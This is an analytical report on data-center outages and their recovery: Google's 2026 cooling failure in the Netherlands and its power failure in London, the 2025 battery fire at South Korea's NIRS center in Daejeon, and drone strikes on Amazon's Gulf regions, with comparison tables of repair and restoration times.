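Google did not publish the starting temperature. If it was 24 °C, the hall warmed by an average of 1 °C every six minutes, about as fast as the server room at Guy's Hospital. That is slow for a total loss of cooling, perhaps because the hall was lightly loaded. The row without power and the storage clusters that shut down early also stopped adding heat.

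Everywan describes two hours as all the time that a full data hall allows. Google never said how full the hall was, though, and a densely packed one could overheat in minutes. Even in this hall, some equipment had much less than two hours. The storage clusters shut down about an hour before the hall reached 44 °C, presumably because they were in a hotter spot or had a lower limit. (The 60 °C reading probably comes from sensors inside the switches, which normally run hotter than the room.)

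The hall may also have become hotter than 44 °C. Google gives that figure for the moment the temperature crossed the safe limit, and many servers kept running for at least another half hour.

Google said in its notices during the outage that its engineers had shut down the storage clusters to protect them. According to the final report, the clusters shut down automatically because of the heat. The timing supports the final report, since Google's engineers received their alert about the hall's temperature at 02:44, twelve minutes after the last cluster had shut down.

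Google told customers even later, posting its first public notice at 05:30, four hours after the dip. It advised VMware Engine customers to shut down their own virtual machines to make recovery safer. By then, Google had switched off all the servers it could reach.

### Running the pumps by hand

Staff restored cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual, so the pumps no longer needed a signal from the controller. Once water was flowing, the chillers could run again. Google does not say when staff did this. The pumps were probably running by 05:43, when temperatures were falling, although the air would also have cooled somewhat after the servers went off.

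The repair took 4 hours and 41 minutes. Switching a pump to manual takes moments, so most of that time must have been spent finding the fault, getting to the equipment and making sure it was safe to run. The failure happened in the middle of the night, and the information was scattered. NetApp's monitoring had raised a temperature alert at 01:32 and VMware Engine's at 02:05, both before the 02:44 alert. The owner's staff may have known earlier, but Google does not say when they noticed or how many were on site.

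An attack that only disabled the controller would probably have stopped the cooling in the same way, and staff could have used the same remedy. That remedy would work only if the pumps had a manual mode independent of the controller and staff could reach them. Even then, the Dutch outage suggests that such a simple fix can take more than four hours.

### Restarting the three services

NetApp Volumes recovered fastest. The first storage cluster was back at 07:08, about an hour after cooling was restored, and according to the final report, all six were working by 08:55. The preliminary report says the NetApp outage ended at 10:10. A notice posted at 09:39 supports the later time, because it still described recovery as in progress.

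VMware Engine's recovery had to wait for a technician. Engineers normally restart its network remotely through console servers, which give them access when the ordinary network is down, but the console servers also needed recovering. The technician arrived at 07:40 and had them running half an hour later. The network was back at 09:33 and the last private cloud at 11:36.

Bare Metal Solution took longest to recover, although it had only nine affected customers. Engineers began restarting customers' servers at 08:23, and Google described the work as largely complete by 10:32. But engineers did not begin restarting the last server until 15:32, and they confirmed at 17:42 that every server was healthy. Google later promised to improve "personnel availability" for this service during major data center failures, which suggests it had too few people that day.

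Restoration took about five and a half hours if measured to 11:36, when VMware Engine and NetApp Volumes were working and most Bare Metal servers were back. Restoring the rest took another six hours. Five and a half hours is much shorter than the 14 hours Google needed in London in 2022, but Google had far fewer machines to restart in the Netherlands.

Google gives three different end times for the outage as a whole.

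| Where the time appears | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading of the incident page | 01:57 | 14:25 | 12 h 28 min |
| Description of the impact on customers | 01:39 | 16:34 | 14 h 55 min |
| Bare Metal Solution timeline | 03:37 | 17:42 | 14 h 5 min |

Google Cloud's incident history gives the shortest duration for the outage, while most of the coverage gives 14 hours and 55 minutes. The end time of 14:25 is when Google posted its last notice, in which it acknowledged that a very small number of Bare Metal customers were still waiting. The latest end time is probably the best one, since it comes from the most detailed record and marks when every server had passed its checks. That was 16 hours and 18 minutes after the dip.

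The first customers lost service at 01:39, two minutes after the third row lost power and almost an hour before the storage clusters shut down. The cause may therefore have been the power failure, perhaps through network switches in that row, rather than the heat.

### Little sign of lasting damage

The four storage units that shut down at 03:37 served Bare Metal customers. Google wrote that they "failed and were shut down due to overheating". They were working again at 05:52, so the shutdown seems to have protected them, although Everywan counts them as lost to the heat.

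Google reported no lost data and no servers that needed replacing. The only equipment it described as broken was the backup power unit on side A, which had failed before the hall heated up. Google may not have mentioned smaller parts that needed replacing, but all the affected Bare Metal servers passed their health checks that day. By contrast, old disks at St Thomas' Hospital had failed in a room cooler than Google's hall.

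Everywan argues that keeping the machines on at 44 °C could have turned a fifteen-hour outage into weeks of replacing hardware. That is plausible but hard to test, because most of the equipment was off within an hour and a half of the hall reaching that temperature.

### Promised fixes

In its final report, Google set a target month for each of seven pieces of work.

- By August, it would find out why the backup unit failed and fix the cause of the overload in the third row. It would also add earlier warnings of power and temperature problems, and write new emergency instructions for NetApp Volumes, with monthly joint drills.
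- By September, it would investigate whether the pump controls had enough redundancy, and improve staffing for Bare Metal Solution.
- By October, it would improve the automatic shutdown of VMware Engine when a hall heats up quickly.

The list omits permanent backup power for the chiller controllers, though the investigation of the pump controls could lead to that. It also omits the construction work, so Google has not said whether the owner will bring in temporary cooling the next time it takes the spare system out of service.

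All the target dates have passed, and Google has not publicly reported finishing any of the work. A copy of Google Cloud's incident feed from 22 November 2026 shows no change to the entry for this outage since 25 July. Google did mark finished fixes as completed in its entry for the London power failure that October. The Dutch fixes may be late, or Google may have finished them without updating the page.

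## London, October 2026: Backup generators fail to start at a Google site

Three months after the Dutch outage, a power failure alone took down an entire Google availability zone in London. On the morning of 20 October 2026, an underground cable outside a data center failed, the backup generators did not start, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The data halls had power again 80 minutes later, but most services took 6 hours and 8 minutes to come back. During the outage, some British bank customers could not withdraw cash or make transfers.

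The zone is europe-west2-b, in the same region as the building that overheated in 2022. Google published a preliminary account after two days, a fuller one on 27 October, and the final version on 4 November, in Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026). Times are in British Summer Time.

### A live feed that the site could not use

The site normally draws power over two utility feeds, A and B, each able to carry the whole load. It also has diesel generators and a standby grid connection, which staff must switch to by hand. The batteries last about five minutes.

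A quarterly generator test on 14 October revealed problems, and staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B to allow repairs. From then on, feed A carried the whole load. According to the 27 October version, staff had also locked the breaker open, a standard precaution that stops anyone from sending current into equipment that people are working on. Feed B was still live up to the open breaker.

The cable fault cut off feed A at 06:53. A programmable logic controller (PLC) should then have started the generators automatically. But its voltage sensors were on the grid side of the breakers, so they measured the voltage reaching each breaker whether or not the breaker was closed. The feed B breaker was open, so feed B could not power the servers, but its sensor still correctly measured voltage. The PLC's logic did not check the breaker's position, so it treated feed B as a healthy supply and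 sent no start command.

The site had a standby PLC in case the active one failed. Both ran identical logic and used the same sensors, so the standby PLC made the same error. A spare controller protects against hardware failure, but neither controller's hardware had failed. A backup with different sensors or separately written logic would have been more likely to catch the mistake. Google has corrected the logic to check both the voltage and the breaker position. It has not said that the two controllers will differ in future, so another error in their shared logic could make both fail again.

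Google did not explain why earlier tests had missed the flaw, including one only six days before the failure. A likely reason is that the logic worked correctly whenever both feeds were connected, so any test in the normal arrangement would have passed.

The site's design should have prevented any outage from a single cut cable, even with feed B out for repair. Estimates of what an attack would do can likewise be too low if they rely on a list of a site's spare equipment, because a hidden fault can make the spares useless.

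### From batteries to the standby connection

Staff on site tried to move the load to another source remotely, through the PLC, but the system blocked the attempt because feed B still read as live. Such blocks exist because connecting two live supplies that are out of sync can wreck equipment. The same misleading reading had also kept the generators off.

The staff realised that they could not fix the remote controls before the batteries ran out, so they turned to the standby grid connection. The servers lost power at 07:00, seven minutes after the cable failed. The batteries lasted slightly longer than their nominal five minutes, perhaps because they were not fully loaded. The standby connection was supplying power by 07:54.

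| London time | Event | Time since the servers lost power |
|---|---|---|
| 06:53 | Feed A fails | – |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out | 0 |
| 07:54 | The standby grid connection supplies power | 54 min |
| 08:20 | The data halls have power | 1 h 20 min |
| 08:50 | Storage devices begin to repair their data | 1 h 50 min |
| 11:13 | Enough storage is ready to prepare for customers' traffic | 4 h 13 min |
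| 11:45 | Google begins to let traffic back in | 4 h 45 min |
| 12:29 | Regional services are fully back in use | 5 h 29 min |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines work | 6 h 8 min |
| 15:03 | Google posts its closing notice | 8 h 3 min |

The repair took 1 hour and 27 minutes, counted from the cable fault. Power could return without any new parts inside the site, so the time was spent on diagnosis and switching. Google did not give a further breakdown or say whether anyone tried to start the generators by hand.

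Google reported no overheating either. The chillers probably lost power along with feed A, but the servers went off seven minutes later and stopped producing heat. A complete power failure is therefore less likely to overheat hardware than a cooling failure.

### Why the storage took hours

In an orderly shutdown, a storage server finishes the changes it is making, copies anything still in memory to its drives, and records that it stopped cleanly. A sudden power loss can interrupt a change halfway through. Suppose a storage system keeps three copies of a bank balance and power fails while it is changing the balance from £100 to £80. Two copies may show £80 and the third £100. When power returns, the software has to check its log of recent changes, work out which figure is right, and correct any copy that is wrong.

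Doing this for one balance takes almost no time, but a zone has a very large number of drives, and they had all stopped at once. Google's engineers saw that many storage devices had shut down uncleanly and decided not to restart the services that depend on them. Restarting them would have let customers' machines read and change data while the storage was still repairing it. Google says that waiting lengthened the recovery for some customers but was meant to prevent data loss.

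Enough storage was ready at 11:13, after 2 hours and 23 minutes of repairs. The repairs took about half of the 4 hours and 48 minutes between power returning to the halls and nearly all virtual machines working. Most of the remaining time was spent on checks and on restarting services gradually. Engineers brought the zone's virtual machines and disks back between 12:01 and 12:29.

The 2 hours and 23 minutes are a rough upper limit on the delay the abrupt cut added, because servers need some checking even after an orderly shutdown. This is hard to confirm by comparison with other outages, because other obstacles can evidently affect recovery time more than how the servers stopped. In the 2022 heatwave, Google powered its servers down on purpose, yet restoration took about 14 hours.

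Google reported no broken servers or drives. It ruled out data loss only for Dataflow, its data-processing service, and did not mention any loss elsewhere. It plans to rehearse losing power to a whole cluster of servers more often, and to make its clusters recover faster when that happens.

### How the other two zones became overloaded

The power failure affected only europe-west2-b, but customers in the region's two healthy zones also had errors and delays. Google attributes these problems mainly to a sudden surge of work into the healthy zones and to management software there that depended on parts of the failed zone.

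If three equal zones share the work and one fails, the load on each of the other two surges by half. Zones that were 60% busy end up 90% busy, which is tight but possible, while zones that were 70% busy would need 105% of their capacity. All three therefore have to stay below two thirds full for any two to carry everything. Google did not publish how busy its zones were. Many customers pay for only one zone and don't move when it fails, which lowers the demand on the others, but those who do move all arrive within minutes.

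At 07:09, nine minutes after the servers went off, software began redirecting work to other zones. This filled their available computing capacity, and requests started to queue or fail. Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' applications, tried to create replacement machines, but it was short of capacity, and the software that handles requests for new machines was overloaded and failing. Engineers steered traffic away from the failed zone and gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity.

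More spare servers would not have prevented every failure outside the zone. Apigee X, a service that manages connections between companies' programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them to work. Google meant to put one copy in each zone, but in some clusters a scheduling error had placed two in the zone that lost power. Those clusters lost their majority, as Coinbase's matching engine had in Virginia, and returned errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes.

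In BigQuery, the data-analysis service, a limit on requests was too broad and caused errors for about 1% of requests from some customers who were not using the failed zone. About 45% of installations of Looker, which makes reports from customers' data, stopped responding at first. Engineers got this down to about 15% within two hours by restarting Looker's messaging system, but then trouble in Kubernetes Engine pushed it back up to 35%.

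### Failover that waited for the failed zone

Some customers who had paid for a copy of their data in a second zone still had trouble switching to it. Google's regional disks, which keep such a copy, did not always detect that the first zone had failed. Google blames an unusual sequence of events and is looking for extra signals that its detection software could use. It is cautious about changing that software, because adjusting it to catch this kind of failure might make it miss more common ones.

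Cloud SQL databases that relied on those disks could not complete their own failover. Most of them recovered by 09:00, once the failed zone had power again, and the last ones came back at 19:00. Cloud SQL had the same problem in London in 2022, and Google promised then to repair its failover software. Google did not say what share of databases failed to switch this time, so it is impossible to tell whether the repairs helped.

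Some databases on AlloyDB, another database service, waited up to 95 minutes for the notification that starts a failover. By then, power had been back in the halls for about 20 minutes. About 4% of the databases in this group then stalled and needed manual recovery.

Other services worked as intended. Bigtable, a database for very large data sets, moved customers who had copies of their data elsewhere to healthy zones, where it had enough capacity. Dataflow sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute, though it also sent a small number to the failed zone. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*, an article for a German storage magazine, advises companies to check that their surviving zones have enough capacity and that the systems managing a failover don't depend on the failed zone. Both conditions held for Bigtable, which supports that advice.

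### Banks, courts and the post

The digital bank Revolut had the best-documented trouble. *Power Outage Hits Google Cloud Services, Disrupting UK Banks* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, reported that the outage disrupted cash withdrawals, bank transfers and card top-ups, and that a source close to the matter blamed Google Cloud. Revolut's status page also listed card payments as affected. The bank said customers' money and data were safe. Its app and cards were still partly degraded at 17:00 (Neely, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, 2026), nearly four hours after Google counted most services as restored.

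Lloyds and HSBC confirmed that customers were having difficulties, and ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) also lists Halifax as affected. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the outage also disrupted remote court hearings.

The evidence that the outage affected other public services is weaker. Reports of trouble at the National Health Service in England, Royal Mail and the delivery company DPD came from Downdetector, a website that relies partly on complaints from users. Royal Mail told Reuters that it was aware of the issues but that letters and parcels were unaffected, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. NHS England did not immediately reply. ING Germany had problems with its app the same day but saw no sign that they were connected to an outside supplier. Nobody has published how many people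 were affected or how many payments failed.

Google found no impact on its own services outside the London region, but its customers use that region to serve people in other countries. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026) reports that Revolut listed 27 services in Singapore as partly unavailable. It also gives a duration of 7 hours and 52 minutes, which is about the time between the 07:08 start on Google's status page and the closing notice. Google's final list has 40 affected products, rather than the 38 in the article's title.

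Three months before the outage, the UK put four cloud companies, including Google Cloud, under the direct oversight of its financial regulators. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority, had warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Singapore's regulator, by contrast, could act only against the banks after the Equinix failure. British banks are still responsible for their own contingency plans. Neely blames the damage on design as much as bad luck, and notes that Monzo, another digital bank, has built a completely separate backup bank for such an event.

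### What customers could learn during the outage

The notices in Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) gave customers little help in deciding whether to move their work. The first appeared at 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the servers went off, and mentioned neither the power failure nor the zone. At 10:24 Google suggested moving work to another zone or region, but still did not say which zone had failed. It named the zone and the cause at 12:12, one minute after its services were available again, according to its final report.

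Some early information was also wrong. Two notices said that Looker Studio, a reporting tool, was unaffected, but it is on the final list. The preliminary report suggested that power had returned when the grid supply did, but feed A was still down and staff had restored power by switching to the standby connection. Google has since promised a system that automatically turns alerts about a failed site into customer notices.

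### Four weeks without the normal feeds

The outage ended within a day, but the cable took much longer to repair. The utility company did not find the damage until 26 October. Google first expected the repair by 30 October, then moved the date to 13 November and expected the site to return to feeds A and B by 17 November. On that schedule, the site would run on its standby connection for four weeks. If that connection failed during those weeks, by accident or through an attack, the site would depend on its generators.

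Google tested the generators on 20 October, soon after the outage, and again on 26 October with the full load. It also rewrote its emergency instructions to include starting the generators by hand and switching to another grid supply before the batteries run out. Staff now practise the procedure twice per shift. The batteries last about five minutes, so staff will have to switch supplies faster than they did on 20 October, when it took about an hour. Google didn't say how long the manual steps took in the later test.

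The flaw might also exist at other sites. Google set a 15 November deadline for checking PLC configurations at sites worldwide that have similar electrical layouts and PLCs from the same manufacturers. It did not say how many sites this includes. By 30 October it had also frozen planned maintenance at other sites with similar layouts, which makes sense because the London flaw had an effect only while a feed was disconnected. In an accident, a shared flaw would probably disable one site at a time, since cables in different cities rarely fail at the same time, but an attack on several sites could trigger it at all of them at once.

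As of the 22 November copy of the incident feed, Google had last changed its entry on 5 November, so the entry doesn't show whether the worldwide checks finished on time. Under a further measure due by 18 December, Google will review PLC code before a new data center opens, and a second team will check the work within three months of opening.

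## Daejeon and the Gulf: Recovery when equipment is destroyed

Except at the London hospitals, most services were back within about 28 hours in all six accidents, because nearly all the equipment still worked once it had power and cooling. Recovery takes far longer when equipment is beyond repair. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped 709 computer systems, and the government took 95 days to restore them all. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and by mid-November Amazon had not fully reopened either cloud region.

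### A fire during battery work

The Daejeon center belongs to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which houses servers for South Korean ministries and agencies. NIRS kept the batteries of its uninterruptible power supply (UPS) in the same rooms as the servers. After a fire at a private data center in 2022, NIRS recognized the danger and decided to move the batteries to the basement. The Daejeon fire broke out during the move.

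The official timeline is in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the government's AI strategy committee. At about 20:15 on 26 September, a battery sparked and caught fire while workers were moving batteries in a fifth-floor server room. A year later the state auditor published its findings, which Financial News' *BAI* (2026) summarises. Subcontractors who lacked the required registration had done the work without the manufacturer's help. They took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. Three days after the fire, the government had dismissed reports that an unqualified company had moved the batteries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed*.

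The battery cells reportedly contained nickel, manganese and cobalt, and Uptime Institute notes that such cells can keep burning without oxygen from the air. The room's fire-smothering gas system went off but had little effect. Firefighters used little water at first because it could have ruined the servers, and the auditor found that NIRS had asked them to hold back. NIRS had also failed to follow its own manual, which called for cutting power to the room and bringing waterproof sheets before the firefighters arrived.

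Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put the fire out, and 384 batteries burned, according to The Korea Times (2025). The fire gutted one server room, 7-1, and destroyed 96 systems. (A system is one government service or internal application, such as the public portal Government24.) Staff cut the power to room 7-1 at 23:02 and shut down every other system in the building between 02:50 and 06:20.

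The government first counted 647 stopped systems, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal. Two weeks later it corrected the total to 709.

### Ninety-five days

Officials regularly announced how many systems were working again. The totals below come from the committee's timeline and The Asia Business Daily's coverage, which runs from *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems* to *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

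| Date in 2025 | Systems working again | Days since the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 47 of 647 | 3 |
| 30 September | 87 of 647 | 4 |
| 9 October | 193 of 709 | 13 |
| 15 October | 309 | 19 |
| 21 October | 424 | 25 |
| 29 October | 584 | 33 |
| 31 October | 631 | 35 |
| 14 November | 693 | 49 |
| 30 December | 709 | 95 |

Half the systems were working after about three weeks, and all 40 in the most important grade were working after five. NIRS finished the work in Daejeon on 14 November, with 693 systems restored (696 according to the Asia Business Daily). The rest were restored at another government data center, in Daegu.

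Destroyed servers explain only part of the delay. The fire destroyed 96 systems, about one in seven, but 516 were still down on 9 October, so at least 420 of those had not been destroyed.

### Why surviving systems took weeks

Cooling for the server rooms on the second to fourth floors was working again at 05:30 on 28 September, about 33 hours after the fire began. Staff started to bring systems back at 20:00 that day, but 38 hours later only 87 were working. After its London power failure in October 2026, Google had nearly all its virtual machines running within five hours of the power's return.

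A vice minister blamed the slow restart partly on the need to replace parts and on the way staff had cut the power. They had cut it immediately, skipping the normal shutdown steps, to keep the damage from spreading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*. But the official timeline shows that the general shutdown began about six and a half hours after the fire started. That might have been long enough to shut down many systems normally, although officials have not said whether the smoke and heat would have allowed it.

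Dust from the fire delayed recovery in the other rooms on the fifth floor. Workers finished cleaning one room on 5 October, and it had power again on 11 October. In another, they were cleaning storage units until 17 October, three weeks after the fire. The committee does not say how many systems depended on these rooms, so we cannot tell how much of the delay came from dust and how much from the abrupt shutdown.

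Only 28 of the original 647 systems had standby servers at another site, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). One agency asked for a standby for a top-grade system in March 2024, but NIRS refused because it had not yet settled its policy on standbys. A NIRS official told the committee that, without standbys, staff lost a lot of time restoring saved data by hand and bringing in new equipment.

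The auditor found that the order of the work also slowed recovery. NIRS's emergency manual did not set recovery times according to systems' importance, so staff concentrated on the rooms with the worst damage. Of the 58 systems that staff should have restored first, 12 took more than three weeks to recover.

### Replacing the servers

On the morning of 29 September, the government expected to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems in two to three weeks. By the afternoon, it expected the work to take four weeks and planned to do it in Daegu. Only 16 systems moved there. The other 693 were running again in Daejeon by 14 November, so at least 80 of the 96 destroyed systems were restored within seven weeks.

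The last 16 took nearly twice as long, and paperwork may have been one reason. On 21 October, 25 days after the fire, the cabinet approved 152.1 billion won for the recovery, including 130.3 billion for computing equipment. It approved the money for moving systems to Daegu only on 11 November, and the last of them was working 49 days later. Some of the work probably began before the money arrived. Still, a member of the committee's task force later warned that government purchasing rules would make it hard to restore a system within five days if it needed new servers. A private company might order equipment sooner but would still have to wait for delivery.

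NIRS estimated the damage at 107 billion won, based on the cost of replacing everything. A study for the auditor estimated the total damage at 351.1 billion won. For 2026, the government planned to spend 306 billion won on standby systems for 134 services, somewhat less than the study's estimate for this one fire. It also plans to close the Daejeon center by 2030.

### The file store without a copy

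One of the 96 destroyed systems was G-Drive, an online storage service for civil servants' files. Since 2018 the government had advised staff to keep their work documents there instead of on their own computers, and about 191,000 people used it. Nobody had kept a copy outside the building, so all the documents on G-Drive were lost.

At the end of October the director of NIRS said there had been "no significant data loss", according to The Asia Business Daily. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of G-Drive, unless the director meant only the other systems. The auditor listed lost work data among the effects of the fire. Some G-Drive documents presumably survive as email attachments or on paper, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

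### Strikes on three Amazon sites

Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates has three availability zones, numbered here by the last digit of Amazon's codes. The attack began on the afternoon of 1 March 2026, when what Amazon first called "objects" struck a data center in zone 2 and started a fire. Amazon described the events in its log of service problems, AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), which takes its title from a later, unrelated fault in Tokyo.

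The fire department cut grid and generator power while it fought the fire, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. At 09:59 the next morning, 17 hours after its first notice, Amazon reported new trouble in the region, which turned out to be a power failure in zone 3. Three minutes earlier it had reported trouble in one zone of its Bahrain region, where a drone had landed near a data center, according to Fortune (2026).

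Amazon's early notices mentioned only a "localized power issue". About 35 hours after the first notice, it confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and damaged its site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires, and said it had to repair cooling equipment. Amazon has not published how many servers it lost, or how much of the damage came from the impacts, the fires or the water. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

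### Why losing two zones was too much

Amazon designed S3, its file storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone. S3 worked normally while only zone 2 was down. When zone 3 failed as well, customers could no longer reliably store or read files anywhere in the region.

Losing a second zone can do much more harm than losing the first. Suppose a storage service cuts each file into two halves, calculates a third piece of the same size so that any two pieces can rebuild the file, and puts one piece in each of three zones. The pieces take up one and a half times the space of the original file, and every file can still be read if one zone goes down. If two zones go down, each file has only one piece left, and none of the files can be read. A full copy in every zone would survive the loss of two zones, but would take three times the space of the original file.

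Amazon did not explain in its notices how S3 spreads its data, but the recovery is consistent with this kind of design. By 3 March, Amazon had changed its software so that customers could store new files and read them back. Full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged sites. Software can store new data on any working equipment, but it can't rebuild an old file when too few of its pieces are accessible.

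Zone 1 was undamaged, and machines already running there kept working. But customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region after the second strike, so zone 1 could not take over work from the other two. The website and the command-line tool that customers use to manage their machines also stopped working for a time. New machines were already harder to get on the first day, when only zone 2 was down and its customers were looking for space elsewhere.

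Zones are meant to fail independently, but drones hit two within a day because an attacker targeted both. Distance between zones helps against a fire or a local power cut, but much less against an attacker who can reach all of them.

### From several hours to several months

On 1 March Amazon told UAE customers that recovery was "multiple hours away". The next day it said recovery would take at least a day, and then that it would be "prolonged". On 30 April it said that restoring normal operations in both regions would take several months, and that it had suspended billing in the meantime. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in zone 2.

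The early forecasts were too short by a factor of hundreds. When Amazon made the first one, it was still waiting for permission to enter the site or restore power, and it presumably didn't know the extent of the damage. Two months later it also badly underestimated the repair time in Virginia.

In Bahrain the damage in March was limited to one zone, and Amazon immediately began advising customers to move their work to other regions. Most did so before a second zone failed in April, which made the whole region unavailable. In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain. According to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), customers who had stayed could not change their databases, move them to another region or restore them from backups held in Bahrain.

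Amazon has not said what disrupted the second zone in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain data center months after the first attack, and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been "destroyed". The article gives no date for the strike, so it's unclear whether the missiles caused the April failure or hit a region that was already down.

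As of 13 November, more than eight months after the first strike, Amazon still listed both regions as disrupted. In the UAE it was replacing equipment and trying to recover what it could from zones 1 and 3. It did not explain why zone 1, which had been working normally in March, was now affected. It had promised an update to UAE customers "in the coming months" and to Bahrain customers in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either region.

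### What held up the repairs

The two events had some causes of delay in common, but only Amazon had to repair its sites during a war.

| Cause of delay | Daejeon | The Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment | 96 systems and 384 batteries | Buildings, power and cooling equipment; number of servers unpublished |
| Unsafe access | Nearly 22 hours of fire, then up to three weeks of cleaning | Power off on the fire department's orders, then safety checks |
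| Supply of parts | Money for new equipment approved after 25 days | Replacement still under way after six months |
| Continuing danger | None | A second Bahrain zone lost in April, and a missile strike |

The delay from destroyed equipment is hard to separate from the delay in getting parts, because the wait for a new server begins when the old one breaks. In Daejeon, most of the destroyed systems were restored within seven weeks, including any wait for parts. Amazon has far more money and buys servers constantly. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. If it had only needed to replace servers, it would probably have reopened at least part of the capacity sooner.

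Damaged buildings are one likely reason for the delay. Another is continuing danger, since a company has little reason to install expensive servers where another missile may destroy them. Two days after the first strike, Amazon called the situation in the region "unpredictable" and advised customers to leave. It has never said how much of the delay was due to the danger, so we can only guess how much each cause contributed.

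Unsafe access delayed recovery most at the beginning. In zone 2, the fire department's order kept the power off even where the equipment might have worked. In Daejeon, the fire kept staff from repairing the cooling for most of a day. Unsafe access alone can't explain delays of several months, although the problem may have recurred each time the fighting came close.

### Which delays an attack on control systems could cause

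An attack that only interfered with control systems would cause no structural or water damage, but it could still destroy some equipment. Old disks may fail in an overheated room, as they did at St Thomas' Hospital. But most servers switch themselves off before they are badly damaged, and chillers have protective controls too. Damage on the scale of Daejeon would probably require a fire. The Daejeon fire began with manual work on racks that still had power, so it is not evidence that a control system can start a fire.

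Waiting for parts would delay recovery only where equipment had broken. After an attack on control systems, that might be a few disks, a pump, or nothing. But a single broken part can delay a whole building's recovery if it is the only one of its kind and no spare is at hand, so the number of broken parts poorly predicts the delay.

Staff would rarely have to wait for firefighters or structural engineers, but they might have to wait until they trusted the controllers and temperature readings before they could safely restart equipment. Neither Daejeon nor the Gulf shows how long that takes.

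Continuing danger is the cause that carries over most directly to an attack on the controls. An attacker who still had access could undo a repair, much as the later strikes in Bahrain added to the damage there. But the operator can disconnect the control network and run equipment by hand, as staff in the Netherlands did with their pumps. Amazon had no such remedy because it could not move its buildings out of range. Running a large site by hand takes more people than a normal night shift, however, and the Dutch staff had only one fault to deal with.

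An attack on control systems could also cause a restart as slow as that of the systems that survived the Daejeon fire. Those systems were slow to return partly because power was lost abruptly, standby servers were missing and there was no recovery order, all of which can happen without a fire. An organisation as poorly prepared as NIRS could therefore be down for weeks after an attack that destroyed nothing, though probably for less time than in Daejeon, since there would be no dust to remove.

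If such an attack disabled two zones of a region at once, it could make stored files unreadable, as happened in the UAE. But the pieces of each file would probably still be on the drives, and customers could read most files again once both zones had power and the operator had checked the storage for errors.

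## Recovery times, damage and bottlenecks compared

Outages that destroy equipment can last months. Even when most equipment survived, the time each stage took varied widely between accidents. The table covers every case, using the intervals defined at the start. "Unknown" means the operator has not published the figure.

| Case | First fault | Failure to shutdown | Repair time | Restoration time | Long tail | Known hardware damage | Spread beyond the building |
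|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London 2022 | Cooling fails in extreme heat | 3 h 32 min | 7 h 40 min | 14 h 15 min | 22 h | Unknown | Two other zones |
| Oracle, London 2022 | Two cooling units fail in extreme heat | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hospitals, London 2022 | Cooling units trip in extreme heat | 1 h 16 min | 5 h 2 min | About 6 weeks | Over 3 weeks | 145 servers, main storage | Both of the trust's sites failed |
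| Microsoft, Sydney 2023 | Voltage dip | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 31 min | 10 h 28 min | 93 h | Storage parts, number unknown | One service in a second region |
| Equinix, Singapore 2023 | Valves closed by mistake | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Banks' backup sites could not take over |
| Amazon, Virginia 2026 | Chillers stop, cause unknown | Unknown | 21 h 30 min | Up to 6 h 14 min | Unknown | Unknown | Messaging service in several zones |
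| Google, Netherlands 2026 | Voltage dip | 1 h 8 min to 3 h 31 min | 4 h 41 min | 5 h 31 min | 6 h 6 min | One backup power unit, servers unknown | None reported |
| Google, London 2026 | Cable fault | 7 min | 1 h 27 min | 4 h 48 min | About 6 h | Outside cable, servers unknown | Two other zones |
| NIRS, Daejeon 2025 | Battery fire | Up to 10 h 5 min | 33 h on the lower floors | About 5 weeks | 60 days | 96 systems, 384 batteries | Unknown |
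| Amazon, Gulf 2026 | Drone strikes | Unknown | Unfinished after 8 months | Unfinished | Unfinished | Buildings, power and cooling equipment, servers unknown | Storage across the UAE region |

Some of these entries depend on which moment counts as the end of recovery. The Sydney entry counts restoration as ending at 22:40 UTC. Microsoft told customers 26 minutes later that most of them should already have recovered, according to Instaclustr's *Azure outage* (2023), an affected company's incident log. Second-hand figures can be very inaccurate. The Sydney chillers were running again after three and a half hours, but Parametrix's *Microsoft Azure Australia Outage* (2023), an insurer's analysis, reports that the cooling units were offline for nearly a day. The insurer may have confused the cooling failure with the outage it caused.

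### Where the time went

In both of Google's London outages, restarting the computers took about 78% of the main outage, measured from when the servers went off until most services worked again. In the next table, the times for Sydney and the Netherlands are measured from when services began to fail, and the time for Virginia is measured until Amazon closed the incident.

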